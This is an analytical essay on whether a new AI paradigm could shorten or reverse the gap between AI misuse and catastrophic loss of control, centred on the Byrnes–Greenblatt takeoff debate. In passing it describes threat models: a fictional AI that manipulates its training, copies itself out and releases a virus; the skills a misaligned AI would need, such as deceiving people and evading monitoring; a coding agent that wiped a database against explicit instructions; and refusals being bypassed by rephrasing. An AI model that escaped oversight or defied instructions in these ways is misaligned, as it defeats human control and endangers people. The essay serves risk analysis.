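# Could a breakthrough in AI research change whether disruptive misuse or catastrophic loss of control becomes possible first?

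## Two dangers and the order in which they are expected

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) deals largely with general-purpose systems, such as chatbots and software agents that can write, program, reason and operate a computer across many fields. Two dangers appear in almost every list of these risks. One is misuse, in which people use an AI system to carry out attacks. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system itself acts against human wishes in ways that nobody can readily stop. Many people who work on AI expect serious misuse to become practical some years before catastrophic loss of control does, and they count on having those years for warning and preparation. That expectation depends on AI continuing to improve by roughly the methods and at roughly the pace of recent years.

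### What the two dangers are

Disruptive misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause large but recoverable harm. For example, a criminal gang could use an AI model to find flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them, then lock a whole country's patient records in one night. Surgeons would cancel operations, some patients would die, and repairs would cost billions, but engineers would restore the systems within weeks and the police would know that the culprits were human. A biological attack that health authorities contain also counts as disruptive misuse.

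Catastrophic loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control, there is no clear way to regain it, and the harm is very large or permanent. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, retells an example from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A fictional AI called Sable manipulates its own training to strengthen aims its makers never wanted, then copies itself out of their computers. It releases a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources. It eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

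Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe it must be. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that some thirty governments support by nominating experts, required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that this left it unclear whether the definition covers cases where people could regain control, but only at enormous cost. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, include those cases by covering scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.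 Stix and colleagues observe that, by this definition, it has arguably happened already. They cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.

Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into degrees to separate such mishaps from catastrophes. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. The degrees depend on severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

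- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion. The figure adjusts for inflation a $1 billion line from a US government risk assessment of 2011.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximal and permanent. Human extinction is the standard case, and four of the twelve scenarios end there.

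The wiped database would count as a deviation. Catastrophic loss of control covers strict loss of control and the most severe cases of bounded loss of control. The dollar figures deserve little weight. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an event that is ruinous but brief. The cheapest of their twelve scenarios also costs about $30 billion, so none of them illustrates a deviation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, cautions that the transitions between these degrees are not sharp.

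### What each danger needs besides capability

Misuse requires a capable model, a person who wants to do harm, access to the model, and safeguards weak enough to bypass. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, puts most weight on the person. He argues that people have seldom had both the motive and the ability to do such harm, because somebody able to release a plague is probably a disciplined, highly trained biologist with a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who would like to kill thousands lacks the skill. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin gas in Tokyo in 1995. A model that could coach an ordinary person through weeks of laboratory work would make such exceptions more common, though Amodei concedes that many such people might still lack the patience.

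Physical obstacles also hinder some kinds of attack more than others. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that anyone planning a chemical, biological or nuclear attack must obtain materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it without detection. A cyberattack, by contrast, needs little beyond knowledge and a computer. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get around these refusals by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, are harder to safeguard because users can remove the protections and the developer cannot recall the model.

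Loss of control can happen without a malicious human, but it requires an AI system with a tendency to act against its overseers and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The tendency can come from training that goes subtly wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what its operators permit it to do. An agent with access to a cloud computing platform could set up new servers or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) elsewhere, whereas a customer-service chatbot has few such opportunities. Stix and colleagues add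 that a malfunction with no hostile goal behind it might suffice if the system had enough reach.

The two dangers overlap where a person deliberately sets an autonomous system loose. Bengio and colleagues list malice, a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to a particular system as possible motives. Such an episode begins as misuse but ends as loss of control if nobody can then stop the system, and it makes sense to class it by how it ends. The AI also needs fewer abilities of its own, because a human accomplice can rent the servers and pass the identity checks. Richard Ngo's *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment (an AI's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend) altogether. But the distinction is hard to do without for questions of timing, because the two dangers may require quite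 different levels of skill from the AI.

### Two thresholds and the time between them

The misuse threshold is the level of AI capability at which disruptive misuse becomes practical for the people who would attempt it. The control threshold is the level at which a system could cause catastrophic loss of control if it acted to do so. Crossing either threshold makes harm possible, not certain. The warning interval is the time from when AI crosses the misuse threshold to when it crosses the control threshold, and it is negative if AI crosses the control threshold first. The capability balance is which danger becomes possible first and by how long.

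The interval between the two dangers depends on how fast capability rises as well as how far apart their thresholds are. Suppose capability lay on a single scale, with the misuse threshold at *M* and the control threshold at *C*, and rose at a steady rate *r*. The interval would then be (*C* − *M*) / *r*, and doubling the rate would halve it without moving either threshold. Real capability does not lie on one scale. Bengio and colleagues call it "jagged", meaning that the same system may excel at hard problems and fail at easy ones. If the two dangers depend on different mixtures of skills, a method that improved one mixture much more than the other could in principle change the order of the dangers as well as the interval between them.

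### Why many people expect misuse first

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave the US Senate an early and clear statement of the usual order in July 2023, sorting the risks of AI by date. He said that within two to three years AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. He placed the difficulty of controlling highly autonomous systems, including a possible threat to humanity, in a "long-term" group with no date. He called the misuse forecast a straightforward extrapolation from progress at the time, and it has held up reasonably well. By mid-2025, Anthropic's own measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in some relevant biological tasks.

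Two months after the testimony, Anthropic built a similar, though less neat, order into its safety rules. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised safeguards against catastrophic risks, such as those that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving bioweapon instructions too unreliable to be useful. Anthropic reserved level 3 for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse "OR that show low-level autonomous capabilities", and left level 4 undefined because it was too far from the systems of the time. The policy therefore put serious misuse and early autonomy at the same level, and left anything more dangerous to later levels. Anthropic has since reworked the scheme. GovAI's *Anthropic's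 RSP v3.0* dates the main revision to February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of notes on the old levels.

Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, gives some support to the same order. It lists six abilities that might emerge relatively soon and could justify costly precautions. Five concern what people could do with AI: two involve chemical and biological weapons, two involve cyberattacks and one involves mass persuasion. The sixth is the automation of AI research. The list is weaker evidence than this count suggests, because Karnofsky deliberately left out some abilities that another item could give early warning of, and AI research stands in for a whole family of autonomous skills. The testimony and the scaling policy both come from one company in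 one summer, and all three sources offer informed judgements rather than measurements.

The reasoning for expecting misuse first is stronger evidence than the number of sources that expect it. Misuse requires only a knowledgeable assistant, because the human attacker supplies the motive, handles the physical work, notices when a step has failed and asks again. The AI can reason openly about how to cause harm, since the person reading its output wants to cause that harm. An AI that acts against its overseers has none of this help. Bengio and colleagues list what it would probably need: the ability to carry out long plans despite obstacles, to deceive people and predict their reactions, to recognise when it is being tested, to evade monitoring, and to keep copies of itself running. It would have to combine several of these in sequence, over a long period, in the real world, where one blunder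 might give it away. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* notes that even if a reckless company let its AI escape easily, the AI would still face the hard problem of taking over.

Some participants in the debate about pausing AI development reject this separation. They argue that a general system good enough to guide a serious attack already has the planning, technical knowledge and problem-solving that a takeover requires, so the potential for misuse and the potential for takeover are the same property. Whether they are right depends largely on the kind of misuse. Coaching a novice to produce a known pathogen requires existing knowledge and patience. Amodei also discusses "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing enzymes might be unable to break down, and he thinks that only an AI far more capable than today's could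 greatly speed up their creation. Such a system might well be near the control threshold too. The case for misuse first is therefore good for the easier attacks and gets weaker as the attacks get harder. It also gives little basis for estimating how much later loss of control would become possible. Redwood Research expects the danger from misaligned AI to rise rapidly around the point where AI can replace large fractions of human mental work.

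### How models are trained, and what would count as a new paradigm

The systems in question are mostly large language models, which are neural networks made of simple processing units. The connections between these units have adjustable strengths called weights. In pretraining, developers run an immense quantity of text through the network and have it predict what comes next. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

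In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results and weakens whatever led to bad ones. Human raters may judge the results, or an automatic check may test whether a sum is right or a program runs. Developers have used this method to produce reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computation on each question.

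Computation matters at every stage, and for most of the past decade larger training runs were the main source of progress. Amodei told the Senate that one could roughly measure a system's power by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that power was growing about six- to twentyfold a year. Chips and factories change slowly enough to forecast, but the figure for algorithms is an average over many discoveries, and the next one may be much larger or smaller.

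A paradigm change is a new way of building or training AI that replaces the previous main source of progress or adds a new one. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* draws a related distinction between invention, the development of new AI methods such as language models, and innovation, the development of products that use them. The move from hand-written rules to networks that learn from examples was a paradigm change. Reasoning systems are arguably another, because they added a second route to better performance alongside bigger pretraining runs. A future candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills from experience after the initial training. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, is an improvement rather than a paradigm change. It has made capable models much cheaper, but it cannot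 advance the frontier by itself because it needs the stronger model first. Cleaner data and larger training runs of the familiar kind are also improvements.

AI methods can change without a sudden jump in capabilities. Amodei maintains that what AI can do has shown "a smooth, unyielding increase" despite recurrent talk of walls and breakthroughs. Hopes of a warning often rest on similarly gradual progress. The researcher who retells the story of Sable finds a different scenario more realistic, in which each generation of AI helps build a slightly less trustworthy successor. The researcher favors this scenario partly because it relies less on a sudden leap, and expects to see warning signs if AI takes that path. A new paradigm might keep progress gradual, as earlier ones perhaps did. Could one instead shorten the warning interval, or carry AI past the control threshold first?

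## Theoretical arguments for and against a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a new paradigm could take AI from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human control within two years, and conceivably within a week. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it "takeoff", and "foom" is slang for an explosively fast one. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance picture language models improving smoothly until they reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning, which he thinks would eliminate most of the warning people hope for.

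### Why a new method might look irrelevant until it was nearly finished

Byrnes starts by observing that in mid-2025 no language model could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without people repeatedly stepping in. Humans manage projects like this without help from a more intelligent being, so some learning method must be capable of them. Byrnes believes language models never will be, however much developers extend them, but he does not defend this belief in the essay.

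Byrnes argues that a better method exists because the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, already uses one. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out randomly wired, much like an untrained neural network. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, but simulations of those theories remain toy models. If one theory were correct and complete, somebody could program a system that learned as the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet found.

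The cortex shows that a very capable learning method is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that the method is simple, or that researchers would put its parts together quickly once they were on the right track. Byrnes's case for that relies on a contrast with how language models learn.

Byrnes calls pretraining imitation learning, because whatever text the model predicts becomes its output, and he credits it with almost all of the models' power. A model inherits human knowledge and habits of reasoning this way, so it becomes useful long before it could have worked those things out for itself. The same process naturally limits it to what people already know, and Byrnes finds it unclear how to make it much better than that. People learn from one another differently. If Bob says something that Alice does not understand, she asks what he means instead of repeating it whenever the same situation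 comes up. Children can even create a grammatical language when nobody around them speaks one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained on data without any grammar would never begin to produce it.

A method that learned as brains do would have no such head start and would have to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go purely by playing against itself. Until the method was close to human level, it would do little that language models did not already do better, so it would attract few users and little money. Byrnes thinks it might be in the position of probabilistic programming today, a technique with a few niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters that most AI researchers ignore. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work that language models could not, it would have overcome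 nearly every obstacle to superintelligence, because every obstacle he can think of would have stopped it earlier. Developers could then give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or run many copies that shared what they learned.

### The numbers

Byrnes guesses that getting from a method's first clearly impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress in language models, which puts the figure in the millions. He allows between 0 and 2 calendar years for a method to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. At the low end, this would happen within a single training run.

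He also expects the new method to need very little computation. A system that thought as well and as fast as a person would need roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. Measured against GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, that is about 2 × 10²² or fewer. Training on a single card might take many months, but he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and reach adult human level in a couple of weeks.

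With these figures, the new method by itself would give almost no warning. Byrnes counts help with bioweapons research among the achievements that would mark the method as impressive, so at most about two years, and perhaps no time at all, would separate a system that could help an attacker from one that could overpower everyone. Language models might have made misuse possible years earlier, but whatever people learned from controlling them would concern a different kind of AI. Byrnes also does not expect the public to get to know the new systems through use. He doubts that engineers would stop to release a product while they had so many easy improvements left to make, and superintelligence might arrive while its developers were still testing.

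### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Most predictions of a fast takeoff rely on AI systems improving their successors, which then make still better ones. Byrnes's does not, and he shows why with a relation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the amount of effort each further gain requires. The relation between them is qualitative, since nobody has units for either, but it distinguishes two ways progress could reach the same speed. In scenarios such as *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rises steeply, but progress still accelerates because huge numbers of AIs doing research raise optimization power even faster. Byrnes thinks the right paradigm would have low recalcitrance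 all the way from its first impressive results to superintelligence, so a small human team would be enough.

The two routes could require very different amounts of labor. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years if they could divide it perfectly. Three million person-years of work would take them 200,000 years, and only an enormous workforce of AI systems could finish it in months.

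Byrnes accepts that self-improvement might happen as well, but thinks it would only slightly shorten an already short period. He disagrees with Yudkowsky, who has historically treated AI that excels at AI research as very important. Byrnes thinks an AI system that good at research would get its skill from a general competence that also worked in every other field, so the dangerous step would already have happened. Evidence about whether AI can automate AI research therefore does little to strengthen or weaken his argument.

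### The case that a worse version comes first

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the best-known opposing view in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that people are already using. Developers usually sell a valuable technology while it is still slow, expensive or unreliable, so each later version enters a world that earlier ones have already changed. Christiano made this view testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so even this "slow" takeoff would be an obvious upheaval.

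People who expect a sudden takeoff, such as Byrnes, often point to human evolution, in which modest changes to an ape's brain led to science and industry. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting apes for skill at science or technology, so large improvements in those skills remained easy to make. AI developers, he argued, are always trying to improve useful abilities and would make such improvements as soon as they could.

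Christiano and Yudkowsky debated at length in 2021 whether a sudden jump was likely. Much of their disagreement was about how efficiently a well-funded field finds its best ideas. Yudkowsky thought decisive insights could go undiscovered for years, while Christiano doubted that so many well-paid researchers would all miss something so valuable. Byrnes notes that Christiano has called the idea of superintelligence emerging from a small group rather than a large industry "improbable and crazy".

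Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value that someone could have made many years earlier are rather rare. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions, but none of these had thousands of specialists and billions of dollars devoted to finding it. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that carried a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved when he wrote, more than 150 years after it was posed. Great rewards therefore do not guarantee a prompt discovery. This answers the objection that someone would already have found the new method, but it leaves open whether a poor version would appear before a good one.

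Byrnes lists speed, scale and copying as ways for AI to overtake humans once it matches them. Christiano thinks developers could use all three before AI reaches human level, to make up for whatever the system still lacked. A system that reasoned worse than a person but ran a hundred times faster, for example, might already be useful. On this view, the system would already be using these advantages when it reached human level, so they could not then cause a sudden jump.

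Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new method do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence for hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think what that bottleneck would be. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on the fine details of the brain.

Christiano has granted that one version of the sudden-jump view is coherent. If brain-like AI were only a few years away, and lesser AI could not have a large impact in that time, superintelligence could arrive in a fairly ordinary world.

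### Could developers combine the new method with language models?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sided with Christiano in a comment on Byrnes's essay. Greenblatt first argued that a weak, incomplete version of the new method would come before the full one, and that developers would combine it with language models. For example, a language model might supply knowledge and fluent speech while an early brain-like component learned from each day's work. The existing trend might then steepen, perhaps sharply, without a sudden jump. Developers could also train the new system on far more human text than any person could read, using as many as 10²⁶ operations, even though the human brain does not learn that way.

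Byrnes doubts that the parts would combine well. He regards the cortex's learning algorithm as the essential ingredient. Language-model researchers already know the brain's other useful tricks, such as learning from errors in predicted reward, and use them where they help. He illustrates his doubt about imitation by imagining a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He thinks it would hinder her understanding, because she benefits from predicting what Bob would say but not from automatically saying it herself.

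Greenblatt objected that language models do more than repeat their training data. Training on random collections of computer code improves them in many other contexts, so data from humans can build general skills. In this view, the question is whether developers can use such data somehow, even if the brain's own algorithm could not use it directly.

Byrnes also defended his forecast by narrowing it. He predicts little research between a system that does impressive things language models cannot do and superintelligence, so a hybrid no better than existing language models would not count against him. That is consistent, but his forecast fails if any hybrid is clearly better than language models and well short of superintelligence. Companies have strong commercial reasons to look for such a hybrid. How easily they could build one depends on how much the new paradigm differs from the current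 one. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats AI methods as a family tree and predicts that the next one will share at least neural networks, and probably deep learning, with today's models. If it does, the old and new methods should be easier to combine.

Another participant in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate innovations rather than a single core, because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful at the time. The genome has ample room for 20 such innovations. On this view, researchers who had found only a few might get AI that was general but extremely expensive, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and would then need a long time to find the rest.

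A third commenter defended Byrnes by comparing a brain-like system to a steam engine. Inventors developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might see nothing move until the last piece was in place. Byrnes likewise replied that a brain-like system with essential parts missing would not yet be impressive. His critic objected that this explains why much of the work might come before the first impressive result, but not why little would remain afterwards. That objection seems right, because Byrnes's prediction of a short final stretch depends on few separate discoveries being left, and we cannot infer that number from the cortex.

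### How long would efficiency take to gain?

In a second reply, Greenblatt proposed a bottleneck that Byrnes could not think of. The first systems of the new kind to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, even if they beat people at some specific tasks, and closing that gap would take time. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster of chips would train a system able to automate large parts of AI research. Greenblatt argued that a simple core would not prevent this delay, because the core of modern language models can be explained in a 30-page guide and those models still took many years of research to develop.

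Byrnes did not fully answer this in 2025 and asked for a list of the improvements that had reduced the computation needed to train language models. In February 2026 he published his own account, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that trend reflects a steady stream of discoveries, a new paradigm would probably have a similar stream ahead of it, and it would be natural to expect Greenblatt's slow climb.

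Byrnes rejects this reading, largely because of an experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Byrnes takes their results to mean that most of the estimated gain came from two changes that matter more as training runs grow: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and its quantity of training data. He thinks all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 contributed perhaps another factor of ten. He concludes that researchers get close to the limit of a given method quite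 fast, a view he loosely associates with Christiano.

One of Byrnes's own examples is nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. He suggests that this might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. The method he imagines would not depend on human data for its abilities, so the relevant research gains are those from algorithms and software, which multiply to about 12. That is far below the factor of 1,000 that worries Greenblatt, and it took an entire industry seven years. Byrnes expects much faster trials if each training run is cheap, but this assumes the low computing needs that Greenblatt disputes. He also says that he has never trained a language model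 and that analogies of this kind are not very strong evidence.

### What AlphaZero's climb implies

Both sides appeal to AlphaZero. Byrnes points out that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that took very little more. Greenblatt tried to measure "very little" by expressing playing strength as the number of standard deviations from the median human player. In a field of 100,000 to a million Go players, a skilled human might be 2 standard deviations above the median and the world's best about 4.5. Greenblatt puts a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, which is 5.5 above the skilled human.

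AlphaZero seems to have gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations would require roughly 24 to 560 times as much computation (10^(5.5/4) to 10^(5.5/2)). Greenblatt gives a rounded estimate of 30 to 300 times and calls this very small "in some ways" but also "not that small".

There is little data behind this. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, rose from about the strength of the world's thousandth-best player at hour 15 to somewhat better than the best player at hour 40, using less than three times the computation. Greenblatt warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, because the model's size and training schedule may suit the end of the run better than the middle. Earlier chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. For AI in general,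 when it matches top humans, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times the computation.

Byrnes responded with a different comparison, likening today's language models to pre-AlphaGo Go programs, which played respectably and drew on human knowledge, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt noted that under this comparison, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work. The new paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. Christiano could accept most of this scenario, which has little in common with a breakthrough by a small team in a basement.

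How quickly developers could scale up the first human-level system 300-fold depends on how much hardware it needs to begin with. If it ran on one gaming card, they would need 300 cards, which a small company could buy. If it already filled the world's largest data centre, they would have to wait. Amodei's 2023 figures implied that the overall power of AI systems grew six- to twentyfold a year, and at those rates a 30- to 300-fold increase would take roughly one to three years.

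### The premises that decide the dispute

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree less about the length of takeoff than their labels suggest. Greenblatt expects it to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade, and his view does not depend on language models reaching superintelligence. Both accept that AI could go far beyond the human level. They disagree mainly about what the world would see beforehand, and that disagreement depends mostly on two premises.

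The first question is whether an unfinished version of the new method would be useful, by itself or inside a language model. If it would, people would probably see, use and misuse it before it became uncontrollable. Greenblatt has the better argument, because developers have strong incentives to make partial versions useful, and Byrnes's reasons for expecting them to fail rest on his own theory of the cortex, which nobody has yet turned into a working system.

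The second premise concerns how much computation the first human-level version would need, and the evidence on it is much more evenly balanced. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about 15 times Byrnes's figure, and that this much training would cost about $200,000 in 2025. If that were enough for human-level AI, thousands of groups could afford it, and few of them would attract attention. With Greenblatt's extra factor of 1,000, the cost would be about $200 million, which only large and visible organisations could pay. Studying language models cannot settle the question, because the disputed method would use computation differently. Some commenters also thought that a lifetime might be the wrong yardstick, since evolution had done a great deal of searching before any human brain began to learn.

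The sudden jump Byrnes describes requires both that partial versions be useless and that the full version not need a giant data centre. If partial versions were useless but the full one did need such a data centre, the jump could still be abrupt, but only a few companies could achieve it. If partial versions were useful and cheap, many people would have them, and there would be some warning, though perhaps not much.

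### What changed in 2026

Newer language models have not changed Byrnes's central view. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) says his main threat model has not changed since 2019. He still holds that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. In July he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* referring readers to his work on efficiency, but he stands by the original argument. He has changed his view slightly on the details. The first version of the efficiency work credited the smaller improvements in learning algorithms with a factor of three to five, and he raised this to ten after readers objected.

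He used to say that language models would plateau, but by early 2026 he had dropped the word because they plainly keep improving in many respects. He now says that in some respects they will never match a human brain, above all in building new concepts on top of other new concepts over long periods. He acknowledged that if he had been pressed for a guess beforehand, he would probably have underestimated what language models could do.

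Byrnes did not change his mind when AI produced striking mathematical results in 2026, such as the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He observed that mathematicians with the right background could quickly follow such work using concepts they already had. AlphaZero, by contrast, went past centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours. The distinction is fair, but it makes his premise difficult to test. He admits that he finds it hard to turn the supposed limitation into concrete predictions about what future language models will fail to do, so each new success can count as the kind of thing they could always do.

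In August 2026 Byrnes was confident that language models could not wipe out humanity and then build an advanced civilisation of their own. He also leaned towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity at all, but he was less sure of this. Only the ability to wipe out humanity matters for the control threshold, since a catastrophe does not require AI to prosper afterwards. His position therefore leaves some room for language models to cross that threshold before any new paradigm does.

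The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he is calling for a pause. Christiano argued in 2018 that weaker AI would come first and be widely used, and that can still be true if stronger AI follows within months.

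## How different breakthroughs would move the two thresholds

A new AI method could shorten the warning interval or reverse it, depending on which abilities improved and who could use them. Most breakthroughs would bring AI closer to the thresholds without moving the thresholds themselves. A worked example with invented numbers shows how much the size and kind of advance matter.

### From one scale to two

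Suppose a single scale measures everything AI can do, with AI at 9 today, the misuse threshold at 10 and the control threshold at 16. Suppose also that attackers can use the best AI as soon as it exists.

| Course of progress | AI reaches the misuse threshold | AI reaches the control threshold | Warning interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | after 6 months | after 3.5 years | 3 years |
| 4 points a year | after 3 months | after 1.75 years | 1.5 years |
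| Jump of 3 points, then 2 a year | at once | after 2 years | 2 years |
| Jump of 8 points | at once | at once | none |

Faster progress shortens the whole interval between the thresholds, while a jump skips part of it. How much a jump skips depends partly on when it comes. If AI had already climbed to 12 at 2 points a year when the 8-point jump came, people would have had a year's experience of practical misuse before loss of control became possible. If both thresholds are on a single scale, though, no breakthrough can reverse their order, because AI cannot reach 16 without also reaching 10.

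The scale can be split into knowledge, such as how to grow a virus or exploit a software flaw, and autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without help. In this example, misuse takes 10 points of knowledge but only 3 of autonomy, because a human attacker does most of the planning. Loss of control takes 8 points of knowledge and 14 of autonomy. AI has 9 points of knowledge and 5 of autonomy. If both rise by 2 points a year, AI crosses the misuse threshold in six months and the control threshold in four and a half years, so the interval is four years. But if a breakthrough adds 9 points of autonomy and no knowledge, AI crosses the control threshold immediately and the misuse threshold six months later, so the interval is minus six months.

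The order reverses only because, in the example, loss of control needs less specialist knowledge than misuse. If loss of control also took 10 points of knowledge, no gain in autonomy could put it first. The assumption is plausible for biological attacks, which may depend on fine details of laboratory technique that an AI relying on hacking, money and persuasion would not need. It is much less plausible for cyberattacks, because an AI that spread across other people's computers would need most of the skills that a criminal gang uses in such attacks. An AI able to overpower everyone could presumably also do great damage on behalf of a malicious owner, so in practice the order may depend more on who has the system than on the mix of skills.

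### Cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out who gets what when training becomes cheaper. They write the performance *p* that an investment of *i* dollars can buy as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Either improvement has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum buys a better model, so the biggest spenders can also reach higher performance than before.

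If a new method cut training costs tenfold, a company with $1 billion could train a model that used to cost $10 billion, and a group with $10 million could train one that used to cost $100 million. The largest investors would still be ahead, so Pilz and colleagues expect them to encounter dangerous capabilities first, including the ability to evade human control, and smaller developers to reproduce those capabilities later. Cheaper training brings misuse nearer mainly by letting more groups train a model of a given capability (the access effect), and it brings loss of control nearer mainly by letting the largest developers train more capable models (the performance effect).

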